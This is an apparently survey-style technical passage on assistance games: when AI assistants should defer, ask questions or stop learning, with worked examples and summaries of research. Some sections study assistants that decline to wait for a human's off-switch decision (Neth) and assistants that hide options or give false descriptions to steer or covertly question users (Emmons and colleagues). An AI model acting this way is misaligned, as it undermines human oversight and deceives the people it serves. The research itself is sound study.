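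Hadfield-Menell thinks that how an assistant should defer depends on how well its designers have identified what matters to the decision. They may have done this well for a self-driving car, whose passenger might need time to work out what is happening before taking over. In that case, the car can weigh its own judgment against the passenger's. In less familiar settings, Hadfield-Menell recommends that the assistant simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

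Designers can also make deference a separate goal instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five utility functions in strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the off switch accessible ranked above the task reward. Learning more about the task then gives the agent no reason to stop deferring. But a human who can always overrule the agent can also do so by mistake. In the off-switch game at $p=0.95$, always waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time is worth 7.5 instead of 9. Designers who doubt the agent's model may find that loss acceptable.

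## Conditions under which asking is never worth it

An assistant that defers or asks questions in order to learn has no reason to do either once it expects to learn nothing useful. Sometimes staying silent is best for the user, who would only lose time by answering. But an assistant that is wrong about the user may also calculate that it is never worth asking the question that would correct it.

### Questions with no net value

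In the kitchen example, the right dish is worth 10, the wrong one −10, and asking a question subtracts 2. Asking about the user's favourite spice is pointless because the assistant would make the same dish after every answer. Asking "Soup or sandwich?" is also pointless if the user is too polite to state a preference and always says "whatever's easiest". Each answer then has the same probability under every $\theta$, so the assistant's belief doesn't change. Even a truthful and relevant answer isn't worth asking for if the question subtracts more than perfect information would add, which is 1.6 at $p=0.92$. Perfect information is worth even less if the user can easily correct a wrong first guess.

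This last test also rules out asking a series of questions. The answers together cannot be worth more than knowing $\theta$, and at $p=0.92$ the penalty for asking even one question exceeds that value.

Finding that one answer is worthless at the current belief is weaker evidence. One dinner guest's reply was worth nothing, but two replies were worth 10. To rule out a series of questions, the assistant has to check every belief that the answers could lead to. Suppose that at each of these beliefs, asking one more question and then acting is no better than acting immediately. With one question left, acting is then at least as good as asking. With two left, the assistant will act after the next answer anyway, so asking is still no better than acting now. The same argument extends to any number of questions.

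Answers that are right at most 60% of the time meet this condition. Such an answer is worth at most 2, a value it can reach only at $p=0.5$, so no series of them is worth asking for at any belief. Eleven independent replies would point to the right dish about 75% of the time, which would raise the expected payoff by 5, but asking for them would lower it by 22.

All of these values come from the assistant's own user model. If the assistant thinks answers are 60% reliable when they are really 95% reliable, then at $p=0.5$ it doesn't ask and misses a net gain of 7. Even if it could learn how reliable people are, it wouldn't correct its estimate, because it would never collect any answers to learn from.

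### Learning that stops too early

An assistant that starts at $p=0.92$ makes the sandwich without asking and is wrong 8% of the time. If the prior is accurate, not asking is still the best policy on average.

Now suppose the assistant cooks every day for a user who always wants the same dish and never comments on the food. One truthful answer would tell the assistant what to cook at every later meal, so with a discount factor of 0.95 it is worth $1.6/(1-0.95)=32$, and the assistant should ask. It should stay silent only if $p$ is above 0.995, in which case it serves the wrong dish indefinitely to as many as one user in 200. With a higher discount factor, the assistant would ask at higher values of $p$, but as long as it discounts the future at all, some users will always get the wrong dish.

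This assistant was nearly certain from the start. The seller in Rothschild's (1974) *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* begins with real doubt and gathers evidence, but may still stop too early. The seller doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at different prices, so choosing between two prices is a two-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between two options with unknown average rewards. Each sale or refusal is evidence only about the price the seller charged. A run of bad luck can make the better price look worse, and once the seller abandons that price, they get no more evidence about it.

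*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) explains that even an optimal seller who discounts future profits has a positive probability of never identifying the best option, which Rothschild called incomplete learning. The seller fully accounts for what experiments could add to later profits, but discounting limits that amount, and after enough bad luck another experiment costs more than its expected return. This seller stops while useful evidence is still available, unlike an assistant that stops deferring because it has learned everything it can. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that the result depends on discounting, and credits Kelly with proving in 1981 that learning is complete without it.

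Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, reduce the problem to two customers, one after the other. Each values the product at 1 with an unknown probability $\lambda$, and otherwise at a known lower amount $\nu$. Charging $\nu$ always produces a sale, so it reveals nothing about $\lambda$. Charging 1 risks losing the sale but provides evidence. The seller should begin with the high price only if

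$$\nu<\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda]+\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{1+\mathbb E[\lambda]}.$$

If every value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this threshold is 0.556, compared with 0.5 for a seller with only one customer. At $\nu=0.6$, the seller charges 0.6 both times and learns nothing, even though there is a 40% chance that a price of 1 would have been more profitable.

Learning can also stop when only two hypotheses remain. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which the probability of a sale at price $x$ is either $1.4-0.9x$ or $0.8-0.3x$. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so neither a sale nor a refusal at that price changes the seller's belief. A seller who considers only the next customer, and gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, will charge exactly 1. The seller will then keep charging 1, although the best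 price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. In the kitchen, a cheese plate that every user likes equally would have the same effect, because nobody's reaction to it would reveal which dish they wanted.

Harrison and colleagues show that a short-sighted seller's prices can converge to an uninformative price, and report that McLennan found the same possibility in 1984 for an optimal seller who discounts the future. They also give two modifications of the short-sighted policy that keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. Without such a modification, a seller stuck at the uninformative price loses only about 0.03 or 0.04 per customer, but the loss continues forever.

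An assistant that remembers what it learns from many users can still fail to learn if it plans for only one conversation at a time. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies a series of agents who start from a common prior and use all the data collected so far. Each agent controls an episode with a fixed number of rounds and chooses the Bayes-optimal policy for that episode alone. Exploring slightly lowers an agent's payoff, and an agent can skip a round for a payoff of zero. Learning typically has a positive probability of failing, however long the fixed episodes are. Longer episodes give each agent more reason to explore, but no agent counts the benefit to later agents.

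Changes in what the user wants do not necessarily restart learning. Keskin and Zeevi examine a decision maker who always acts as if the current estimate were certain. They find that the estimate can stay stuck at a wrong value even when the unknown quantity fluctuates, unless the quantity drifts away from that value fast enough. Deliberately varying the decisions slightly is a more dependable remedy. This decision maker is not Bayes-optimal, but many practical systems also estimate first and then optimise.

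### Priors that hide the right answer

An assistant whose prior rules out the user wanting salad can never learn that the user wants it, and has no reason to ask. It calculates the value of asking "Would you like something else?" by averaging over the users it considers possible, all of whom would say yes only by mistake. If the user asks for salad, the assistant either treats the request as a slip of the tongue or, if its model doesn't allow for slips, cannot apply Bayes' rule.

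A Bayes-optimal agent may never find exploring worthwhile, even if its prior gives the truth a positive probability. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior gives some weight to every computable environment. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts a lot of weight on an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment produces exactly the observations the agent would otherwise expect, so the agent never gets evidence against it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the agent will depart from the policy only when it expects so little reward from following it that it has little to lose.

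In the same way, a much less extreme prior can keep an assistant from ever asking. Suppose the assistant assigns a 9% probability to any question making the user leave for good, a loss of 100. That adds an expected loss of 9 to the usual loss of 2 from asking, for a total of 11, while an answer is worth at most 10. The assistant therefore never asks, so the 9% never changes. In fact, the user doesn't mind questions, which the assistant already considers 91% likely and could confirm by asking once.

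*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes adding exploration to AIXI as a way to reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current belief and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes an agent try different actions, but it may not make an assistant ask questions. If each hypothesis specifies what the user wants, an assistant acting as if one were true has nothing to ask about.

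### Users who do not know the answer

The standard assistance game assumes that the human knows $\theta$. If the user has never tried either dish, their answer to "Soup or sandwich?" is no better than a coin toss, so asking is worth nothing. If the assistant serves the sandwich one day and the soup the next, the two meals are worth 0 in total, but afterwards the user can answer. Over seven meals, tasting both and then asking yields $5\times10-2=48$, whereas guessing every time has an expected value of 0.

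*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation with a robot that sees the user's requests but never the rewards. In each round, the user requests one of several options, and the robot chooses that option or a different one. The user then sees which option the robot chose and the reward it produced.

If the user already knows which option is best and requests it most often, the robot can choose the most frequent request and its expected total loss will stay finite. This method can fail permanently if the user is still learning. Suppose the user always requests whatever has worked best so far, and the better of two options does badly on its first try. The user goes back to the other option, the robot follows, and neither ever tries the better one again. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this by giving the user every option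 repeatedly but less and less often, provided that the user most often requests the option with the best average so far.

They also trained neural networks to help simulated users over 50 rounds with four options. Some networks learned to help a user who was still learning in a particular way, and another learned to help a user who knew the best option but sometimes chose at random.

| How the user learns | Change in reward, correct user model | Change in reward, robot assumes the user knows |
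|---|---|---|
| Usually requests the best so far, sometimes a random option | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal bandit strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The user who switches after every failure performs badly alone but is easy to help, because the robot can infer from each request whether the last option produced a reward. With the robot's help, this user's total loss was 3.5, close to the 3.2 lost by the best user acting alone. Users who learn well but reveal little are harder to help. For the robot to choose wrongly among $N$ options with probability at most $f$, the user's requests must provide at least $(1-f)\log_2N-1$ bits of information about which option is best. For 1,024 options and a 10% error rate, that is 8 bits.

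In another version, the robot either let the user choose or chose without seeing a request. The trained robot first tried the options itself so the user could learn about them, watched the user choose, and then settled on the option that seemed best. An assistant that assumes its user already knows the answer would skip the first stage and start collecting answers too early.

Lawrence Chan later concluded that the paper's main contribution was showing that robots need to model how people learn. He thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting and that a test with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. Little AI safety research has built on it since. Because the users were simulated, it is still unclear how much a robot with an imperfect model of human learning could help real people.

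### Assistants that avoid free information

Good's theorem that free information never has negative value assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the worst possible reward and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. For rewards $x_1<x_2<x_3$, the value is

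$$x_1+r\big(\Pr(X\ge x_2)\big)(x_2-x_1)+r\big(\Pr(X\ge x_3)\big)(x_3-x_2).$$

With $r(p)=p$ this is ordinary expected utility. With $r(p)=p^2$ the agent is averse to risk.

Suppose an assistant with $r(p)=p^2$ is 90% sure that the user wants the sandwich, and can also serve a cheese plate worth 5 to everyone. It values the sandwich at $-10+20\times0.9^2=6.2$, so it would make that. Suppose it can then get a free answer that is 60% reliable. If it hears "soup", the probability that the user wants the sandwich falls to 0.86 and the sandwich's value falls to 4.7, so the assistant will serve the cheese plate. If it hears "sandwich", it will make the sandwich.

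Before it asks, the assistant can see where this leads. It has a 54% chance of getting 10, a 42% chance of getting 5 and a 4% chance of getting −10. It values this prospect at

$$-10+15\times0.96^2+5\times0.54^2=5.3,$$

which is less than 6.2. It would therefore refuse the answer, and would even give up a little reward to avoid hearing it. Most of the time when it hears "soup", the user wanted the sandwich. The assistant would like to ignore the answer, but it knows that it won't once it has heard it. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would make the sandwich whatever it heard, so the answer would be worth zero to it.

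Agents with imprecise beliefs, which have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, can refuse information for another reason. One cautious rule for such an agent is to choose the action whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest. Suppose the sandwich has a probability of exactly 0.8 and an expected reward of 6, and the cheese plate is worth 4, so the assistant would make the sandwich. It can ask, but it knows only that the answer's reliability is between 20% and 80%, perhaps because it doesn't know whether a nod means yes or no in the user's country.

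Whichever answer the assistant gets, its probability for the sandwich then ranges from 0.5 to 0.94. The lowest expected reward for the sandwich is 0, so the assistant serves the cheese plate. Even with no penalty for asking, the answer has reduced the reward it expects from 6 to 4, and it would have been better off not asking. This is the kind of failure behind Bradley and Steele's result about imprecise beliefs.

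*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) applies both exceptions to the off-switch game. If an assistant would rather not learn what the human thinks, it has no reason to wait for the human's decision. Neth argues that designers might want machines that take account of risk and ambiguity, since many people do, but such machines would not be guaranteed to defer.

An assistant may also doubt that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general, and a sufficiently advanced machine would know that its updating could malfunction. Neth points out that if an assistant has any nonzero probability of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which its best choice is to refuse free information. This may matter little in practice if malfunctions are rare. In the kitchen, a 1% chance of updating incorrectly lowers the expected reward by at most 0.2, so it could lead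 the assistant to refuse an answer only if that answer is worth less than 0.2.

Even an assistant that always values information may decline to defer to a user who makes mistakes. In Neth's example, a personal assistant decides whether to book a hotel. The booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If the user's signal is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting for the signal has an expected value of $40.5-41\varepsilon$, so booking immediately is better once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

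At 2%, the assistant would still be willing to hear the user's opinion if listening had no downside, but it would book the hotel whatever the user said. Deferring is worse than listening here because an assistant that defers can't ignore a refusal.

Neth accepts that an assistant with a good prior can reasonably ignore the user. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify a person's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences may be just as hard. Neth sees this as a dilemma for attempts to prove that AI is beneficial. Strong assumptions lead to useful guarantees but may not describe real machines, and weakening them to cover more machines means proving much less.

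### When the human also has something to learn

Good's theorem is about one decision maker, but an assistance game has two. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever withhold information when both see only part of the world. It defines an action as interfering if another action would have the same effects and rewards but give the human a more informative observation.

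In one example, a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which, but can communicate only by hiding versions from the list. It does best by hiding the incompatible ones, so that the programmer chooses one that works. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves hiding something. If the assistant knows nothing beyond what the human knows, and both act optimally, it never needs to interfere.

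Each act of hiding, taken alone, removes information. But a programmer who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and could not tell this from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore compare whole policies to extend the theorem to two players. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's does not interfere. The reason is that if the assistant switches to a more informative policy with the same effects, the human can randomly discard the extra information and behave as before. The pair then does at least as well, just as a single decision maker can ignore a useless answer.

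This guarantee needs a human who responds in the right way. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two computers for a job. The assistant wants to know whether the user prefers machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary ones, but both available machines are ordinary, so simply picking the better one would reveal nothing about this preference. The assistant can learn it by making one machine look like the other kind. The false description serves as a hidden question, and the answer helps the assistant schedule later jobs.

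The user and assistant could instead agree beforehand on what each choice would mean, so that the user's choice signals the preference, but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. If both can send each other messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing and the user needs no such agreement. Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time and can be misunderstood. Asking openly makes sense for one decision but may become a burden over many, so a penalty meant to limit interruptions could give an assistant a reason to get the same information covertly.

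Human error gives the assistant another reason to hide information. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the user a short summary, which lists only the better option, or a full manual, which also gives the values. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, a user who reads the summary compares 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual gets 3.86, because people in this model make more mistakes when the difference is small. The assistant would therefore show the summary, though the gain here is tiny.

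Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing between five products. The user saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant saw the other attribute for some of them and could hide products from the user. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. As its private information increased, it did better by hiding more products. When the user chose almost at random, hiding four of the five was best, which amounted to choosing for the user.

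These players all want the same thing. When players want different things, questions can become useless because people have reason not to answer honestly. In Loginova and Taylor's main model, the seller meets the same buyer twice. A buyer who accepts a high price reveals a willingness to pay it again, so the buyer may refuse even when the product is worth the price. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, the seller never learns anything from the first price about the buyer's lasting willingness to pay. A shopping assistant that works for the shop might get equally unhelpful answers if it asks customers about their budgets.

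### Designs that keep asking

A designer who doesn't trust the assistant's prior can make it ask more often than it calculates is best. If the assistant in the kitchen asks before one in twenty meals, chosen at random, the questions subtract an average of 0.1 per meal from its reward. These questions would soon correct the mistaken belief that users leave when asked a question. They would not help a user who wants salad unless the designer also gave the assistant some way to respond to answers its model rules out.

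Trying things at random is more dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two doors leads to lasting reward and the other to nothing, and the assistant cannot go back. No rule for choosing a door can guarantee a good result whichever door has the reward. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such permanent mistakes traps. According to the paper, most earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning either assume there are no traps or allow many fatal mistakes during training.

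Kosoy's agent can instead delegate some of its actions to an advisor. It uses a form of Thompson sampling with an added rule for deciding which actions to delegate. Kosoy proves an upper bound on the agent's regret even when the environment contains traps. The guarantee covers a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states. It also requires an advisor who never falls into a trap and has at least a minimum chance of taking the best action. The designer must set the agent's parameters in advance to suit how much it discounts the future.

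Michael Cohen and colleagues show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment has to keep trying things. Under an assumption about the real environment, it will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself with probability 1. They propose an alternative, Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor act, with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. This exploration is safer, but Mentee is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, not optimal behaviour. Because it is guided by information gain, it may also call on the mentor to learn things that will never affect a decision.

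*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, examines how often such an agent must ask a mentor for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. In general, an agent must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, and the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

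## Optimal questions computed in small models

Given the possible states, the prior over $\theta$ and a user model, a planner can compute a policy for an assistance problem without any training. If the solver is exact, the policy's behavior follows entirely from how the problem is specified, so researchers can change one part, such as the penalty for asking a question, and see what difference it makes. But planning is so hard that exact solutions can be computed only for small problems. Most researchers also test their policies on simulated users who behave as the user model predicts. A high score then shows that the policy suits such users, but doesn't show whether real people behave the same way.

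### Pricing a question to an operator

A robot's operator often cannot watch it all the time, so the robot has to decide when to call for help. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, have the robot put a price on each question it could ask. Let $\pi$ be its best policy before asking and $\pi_r$ its best policy after hearing answer $r$. The gain from that answer is

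$$\mathrm{Gain}(r)=\mathbb E_{b_r}\big[V^{\pi_r}\big]-\mathbb E_{b_r}\big[V^{\pi}\big],$$

where $V$ is long-run reward and $b_r$ is the belief after the answer. The formula scores both policies under the new belief, so even bad news never has a negative gain. In the kitchen at $p=0.75$, with answers that are 80% reliable, the assistant expects 1.4 after hearing "soup", but making the sandwich anyway would be worth −1.4, so the gain is 2.9. Hearing "sandwich" changes nothing and has a gain of 0. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 1, which is the value of information again.

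The robot asks the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting the penalty for asking, provided the result is positive. Cohn and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the robot can ask only one question, must ask it now, and never revises its policy after the answer. The rule is myopic about learning, but the expected gain includes all later rewards.

Cohn and colleagues tested the solver in a tree of seven states, where the robot makes two moves, and in a three-by-three grid with penalties on the way to a goal. The robot could ask what an action would do or what rewards a state offered. The unknown quantities were continuous, so each task had infinitely many possible versions. The solver sampled possible answers and tasks, and planned for the average task. They compared the question it chose with a random question and with two hindsight standards that no real robot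 could meet.

| Question about | World | Random question | Expected myopic gain | Best single question in hindsight | Best question for each task in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of an action | Tree | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Effects of an action | Grid | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 3.12 |
| Rewards | Tree | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.127 |
| Rewards | Grid | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

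Each figure is the average reward that the question adds, so the robot should ask only if the penalty for asking is no larger than that. If the penalty is 1, the robot in the grid should ask about rewards but not about the effects of its actions.

The rule overvalues a question when other information will arrive later. In the tree, the robot estimated that asking about an action was worth 0.021, but the question added only 0.012 when two other random facts were revealed afterwards. With a penalty of 0.015 for asking, the robot would have asked and ended up worse off.

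Cohn and colleagues also tried a version of the rule that delays the question for as long as every possible answer would lead to the same next action. In the grid, this raised the value of asking about actions from 0.715 to 0.869, because the robot could first see which hazard it had wandered near. Delaying made no difference to questions about rewards, which were already useful before the robot set off.

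When the robot could ask two questions, applying the rule twice did about as well as the best fixed pair. For rewards in the grid it did better, 2.31 against 2.13, because the second question could depend on the first answer. For actions in the grid it did slightly worse, 1.17 against 1.25, because the rule doesn't take into account how one question can prepare for another.

### Rewards the agent cannot see

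In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward for an action only if it asks, and asking reduces its total reward. Suppose an assistant can serve a familiar dish worth 5 or a new dish that is equally likely to be worth 0 every time or 10 every time, and the user never comments unless asked. Serving the new dish, asking for a rating and then serving the better dish yields an average of 5 at the first meal and 7.5 at each later one. With $n$ meals left, including the first, the rating therefore adds $2.5(n-1)$ to the expected total. If asking subtracts 12 from that total, the assistant should ask only when at least six meals remain.

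Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, compared heuristics for deciding when an agent should accept a penalty to see its reward, because the exact value of seeing it is intractable even in bandit problems. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the usual ways of encouraging exploration don't help with this decision. For example, optimism about untested options makes an agent try the new dish but gives it no reason to find out whether people liked it. Their planner simulates possible futures and approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as it gets more computing time. It was close to optimal on small problems, and on larger ones it beat a standard learning agent with special heuristics added.

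Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, hide the rewards completely and give the agent several people to ask. Their hidden utility bandit has items whose utilities the agent cannot see, arms that produce those items at unknown rates, and teachers who know the utilities. At each step the agent either pulls an arm, in which case it sees the item and receives its utility without learning how large it is, or asks a teacher which of two randomly chosen items is better. Teachers follow the Boltzmann model, and each has a level of reliability and a fee.

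In the main test, the agent recommends one of three conferences to a student each day. The conferences publish different mixtures of application, benchmark and theory papers, and the agent can ask one of three professors which kind of paper is more relevant to the student. Asking has no penalty except that it uses up a day.

Knowing the order of the three kinds of paper is not always enough to choose the better conference. Suppose application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. A conference with 80% application and 20% theory papers then averages 6.6, and one with 20% application and 80% benchmark papers averages 5.6. If application papers are worth 6 instead of 8, the order is the same but the second conference is better, at 5.2 against 5.0. A perfectly reliable professor would give the same answers in both cases. A less reliable one makes more mistakes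 when two items are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap is.

The agent planned with POMCPOW, a tree search that simulates futures from samples of the agent's belief. Freedman and colleagues ran it 25 times on each of 20 tasks, with 1,000 steps per run. The baselines had a fixed feedback phase of 50, 100 or 200 steps, in which they mixed random recommendations with questions. After that phase, they estimated the utilities once and always recommended the conference that looked best. Freedman and colleagues designed the baselines to resemble the usual practice of collecting human feedback before training a chatbot on it.

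The planner earned the most discounted reward. It asked fewer questions at the start, when a lost day matters most, and kept asking occasionally, so it could still correct a mistaken estimate. The baselines with phases of 100 and 200 steps found the best conference about as often but lost more reward while exploring.

The planner chose whom to ask as well as when, and the choice of professor may explain much of its advantage. The baselines relied on the middle professor, who was so unreliable that, with the relevance scores above, they would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only 52% of the time. The planner could ask the nearly perfect professor instead. When Freedman and colleagues had it ask a randomly chosen professor, it recommended all three conferences about equally and usually failed to find the best.

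A second experiment modelled a COVID-19 vaccine trial, with symptoms as the items, two vaccines and no vaccine as the arms, and three kinds of test as the teachers. The planner identified the better vaccine with few tests, but a baseline that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward. A Bayes-optimal policy cannot do worse than this baseline on average over its prior. The planner may have done worse because it was only approximate or because the experiment used a single set of true values.

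### People who signal without being asked

The teachers in these studies speak only when the agent asks them. In an assistance game, the human can also choose actions to show the robot what they want. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) computed how a human and a robot would cook together if each reasoned about the other. In one example the human wants soup, the robot initially expects salad, and only salad needs spinach. On the second turn the human does nothing. A robot using standard inference assumes that people act as if it already knew their goal, and it fails to work out that the human wants soup. A robot that expects the human to teach it infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to chop spinach.

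Because signals and interpretations depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and, at each step, look for a consistent pair. With four possible recipes and no initial clue, the pair made the right one this often:

| Human's reliability | Standard inference | Each reasons about the other |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta=2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta=5$ | 46% | 97% |
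| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The simulated human behaves differently in the two columns, so the rise from 46% to 97% is not due to a better robot alone. There may also be more than one solution. If a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, "blue means red" works as well as "blue means blue", as long as both players use the same code. A planner can find either code, but its solution doesn't show which one a person will have in mind.

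Computing such solutions used to be very slow, because the equivalent POMDP has so many actions. Malik and colleagues reduce them to the robot's own actions with a generalised Bellman update, which uses the fact that the human knows $\theta$. When the planner evaluates a robot plan $\sigma$, it has already worked out how the robot would continue after each human action, so it can calculate what each action is worth to a human with a given $\theta$:

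$$Q_H(a_H)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_A)\,\alpha_{\sigma(a_H)}(s',\theta).$$

Here $\sigma(a_H)$ is the robot's continuation after $a_H$, and $\alpha$ is the value of a plan in a given state under a given $\theta$. The planner then feeds these values into the user model:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid Q_H)\,Q_H(a_H).$$

For a perfectly rational human, $\pi_H$ picks the action with the highest $Q_H$, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal. The update also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on $Q_H$. The update reduces the computation at each step by a factor of $|\mathcal A_H|^{|\Theta|}$.

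With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

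In the solution for the soup-or-sandwich kitchen, the robot starts with the meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Someone cooking alone would waste a turn by doing nothing, but here the robot can infer from it which dish to make.

Even with this update, the planner has to consider every belief the robot might come to hold, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac think is too slow for a robot in the middle of a task. Their 2026 method, the most recent in this line of work, avoids the problem in games where one action can reveal the person's goal. It starts with a literal robot, which assumes that the person ignores it. It then computes how a person would act under each goal if they foresaw the literal robot's responses. The real robot interprets its user's actions as coming from such a person.

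In the block-building example, each correct block adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1. Suppose the literal robot gives the first shape a prior probability of 0.2 and the L a probability of 0.8, and usually but not always makes the move it thinks better ($\beta=1$). A person who wants the first shape then expects a score of 0.68 from placing a block sideways and −0.24 from placing it upward. A person who wants the L expects 1.32 from sideways and 1.76 from upward. Each goal has a different best move, so a sideways block shows that the person wants the first shape. This depends on the literal robot's occasional mistakes. If it always made the move it thought better, it would finish the L after either block, and neither person would have a reason to prefer one move.

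The method is optimal when every goal has its own signals and sending them doesn't stop the pair from doing as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip example doesn't meet this condition, because the human gives up 0.02 to send the signal. The algorithm checks the condition first and stops if it doesn't hold. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have demonstrated the method only on the two-shape example, without human participants.

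### Proposals and actions that draw out the goal

An assistant that proposes a change and waits for approval relies on the user being able to judge the proposal. A programmer may reject a large rewrite because checking it would take too long, even if it is good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by making the probability of acceptance

$$\Pr(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\Delta V-\rho\, g(d))}}.$$

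Here $\Delta V$ is how much the user would gain from the change, $d$ is the size of the change, and $g$ increases with $d$. $\rho$ sets how hard the user finds it to evaluate large changes, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the user distinguishes good proposals from bad ones. The assistant has to learn $\rho$ and $\kappa$ as well as the user's goal.

The proposals that reveal most about $\rho$ are ones the user will probably reject. With $\kappa=1$, $\rho=0.5$, $\Delta V=d$ and $g(d)=d^2$, the user accepts a change of size 2 half the time and one of size 3 only 18% of the time, but the response to the larger change carries about three times as much information about $\rho$. Zhu and colleagues' planner looks two proposals ahead and counts this information only if it leads to a better second proposal.

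One test of the planner used a path that splits into four branches, one of which leads to the simulated user's goal. The assistant could make five proposals. When large changes were hard to evaluate, the planning assistant reached the goal in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for a myopic assistant with the same user model and 99% for a planner that knew the user's parameters. When proposals were easier to evaluate, looking ahead brought no benefit.

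A smaller task had two possible goals and allowed two proposals. The assistant could propose a final result at once or first test the user's reaction to an intermediate step. The planner always tested first and reached the preferred goal 81.5% of the time. Another planner also looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn from the user's first response. It never tested and reached the preferred goal 55.5% of the time. The user's final reward rose much less, from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was worth 4 and the preferred one 5.

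A robot can also arrange the work so that the user's next action reveals the goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a cooking robot that knows 30 recipes and takes turns with a human. It fetches things that many recipes need, which leaves the distinctive steps to the human. For example, if the goal could be a salad or a stew, the robot finishes gathering the shared ingredients, and the human then reveals which by putting the kale in the bowl or the pan.

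The robot searches four moves ahead. It predicts the recipe with a trained network and chooses moves using a score that combines progress with information. Ghose and colleagues set the score's weights by trial and error, so the policy is not Bayes-optimal. In simulation, recipes took 18.7 steps on average, and the robot's mistakes added 0.70 steps. A robot that sought the most information about the goal added 7.02 steps and often fetched items the recipe didn't need. One that updated its belief without trying to influence the human added 11.0. On a real robot, the new method added one step in one trial and three in another, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. However, one of the researchers played the human.

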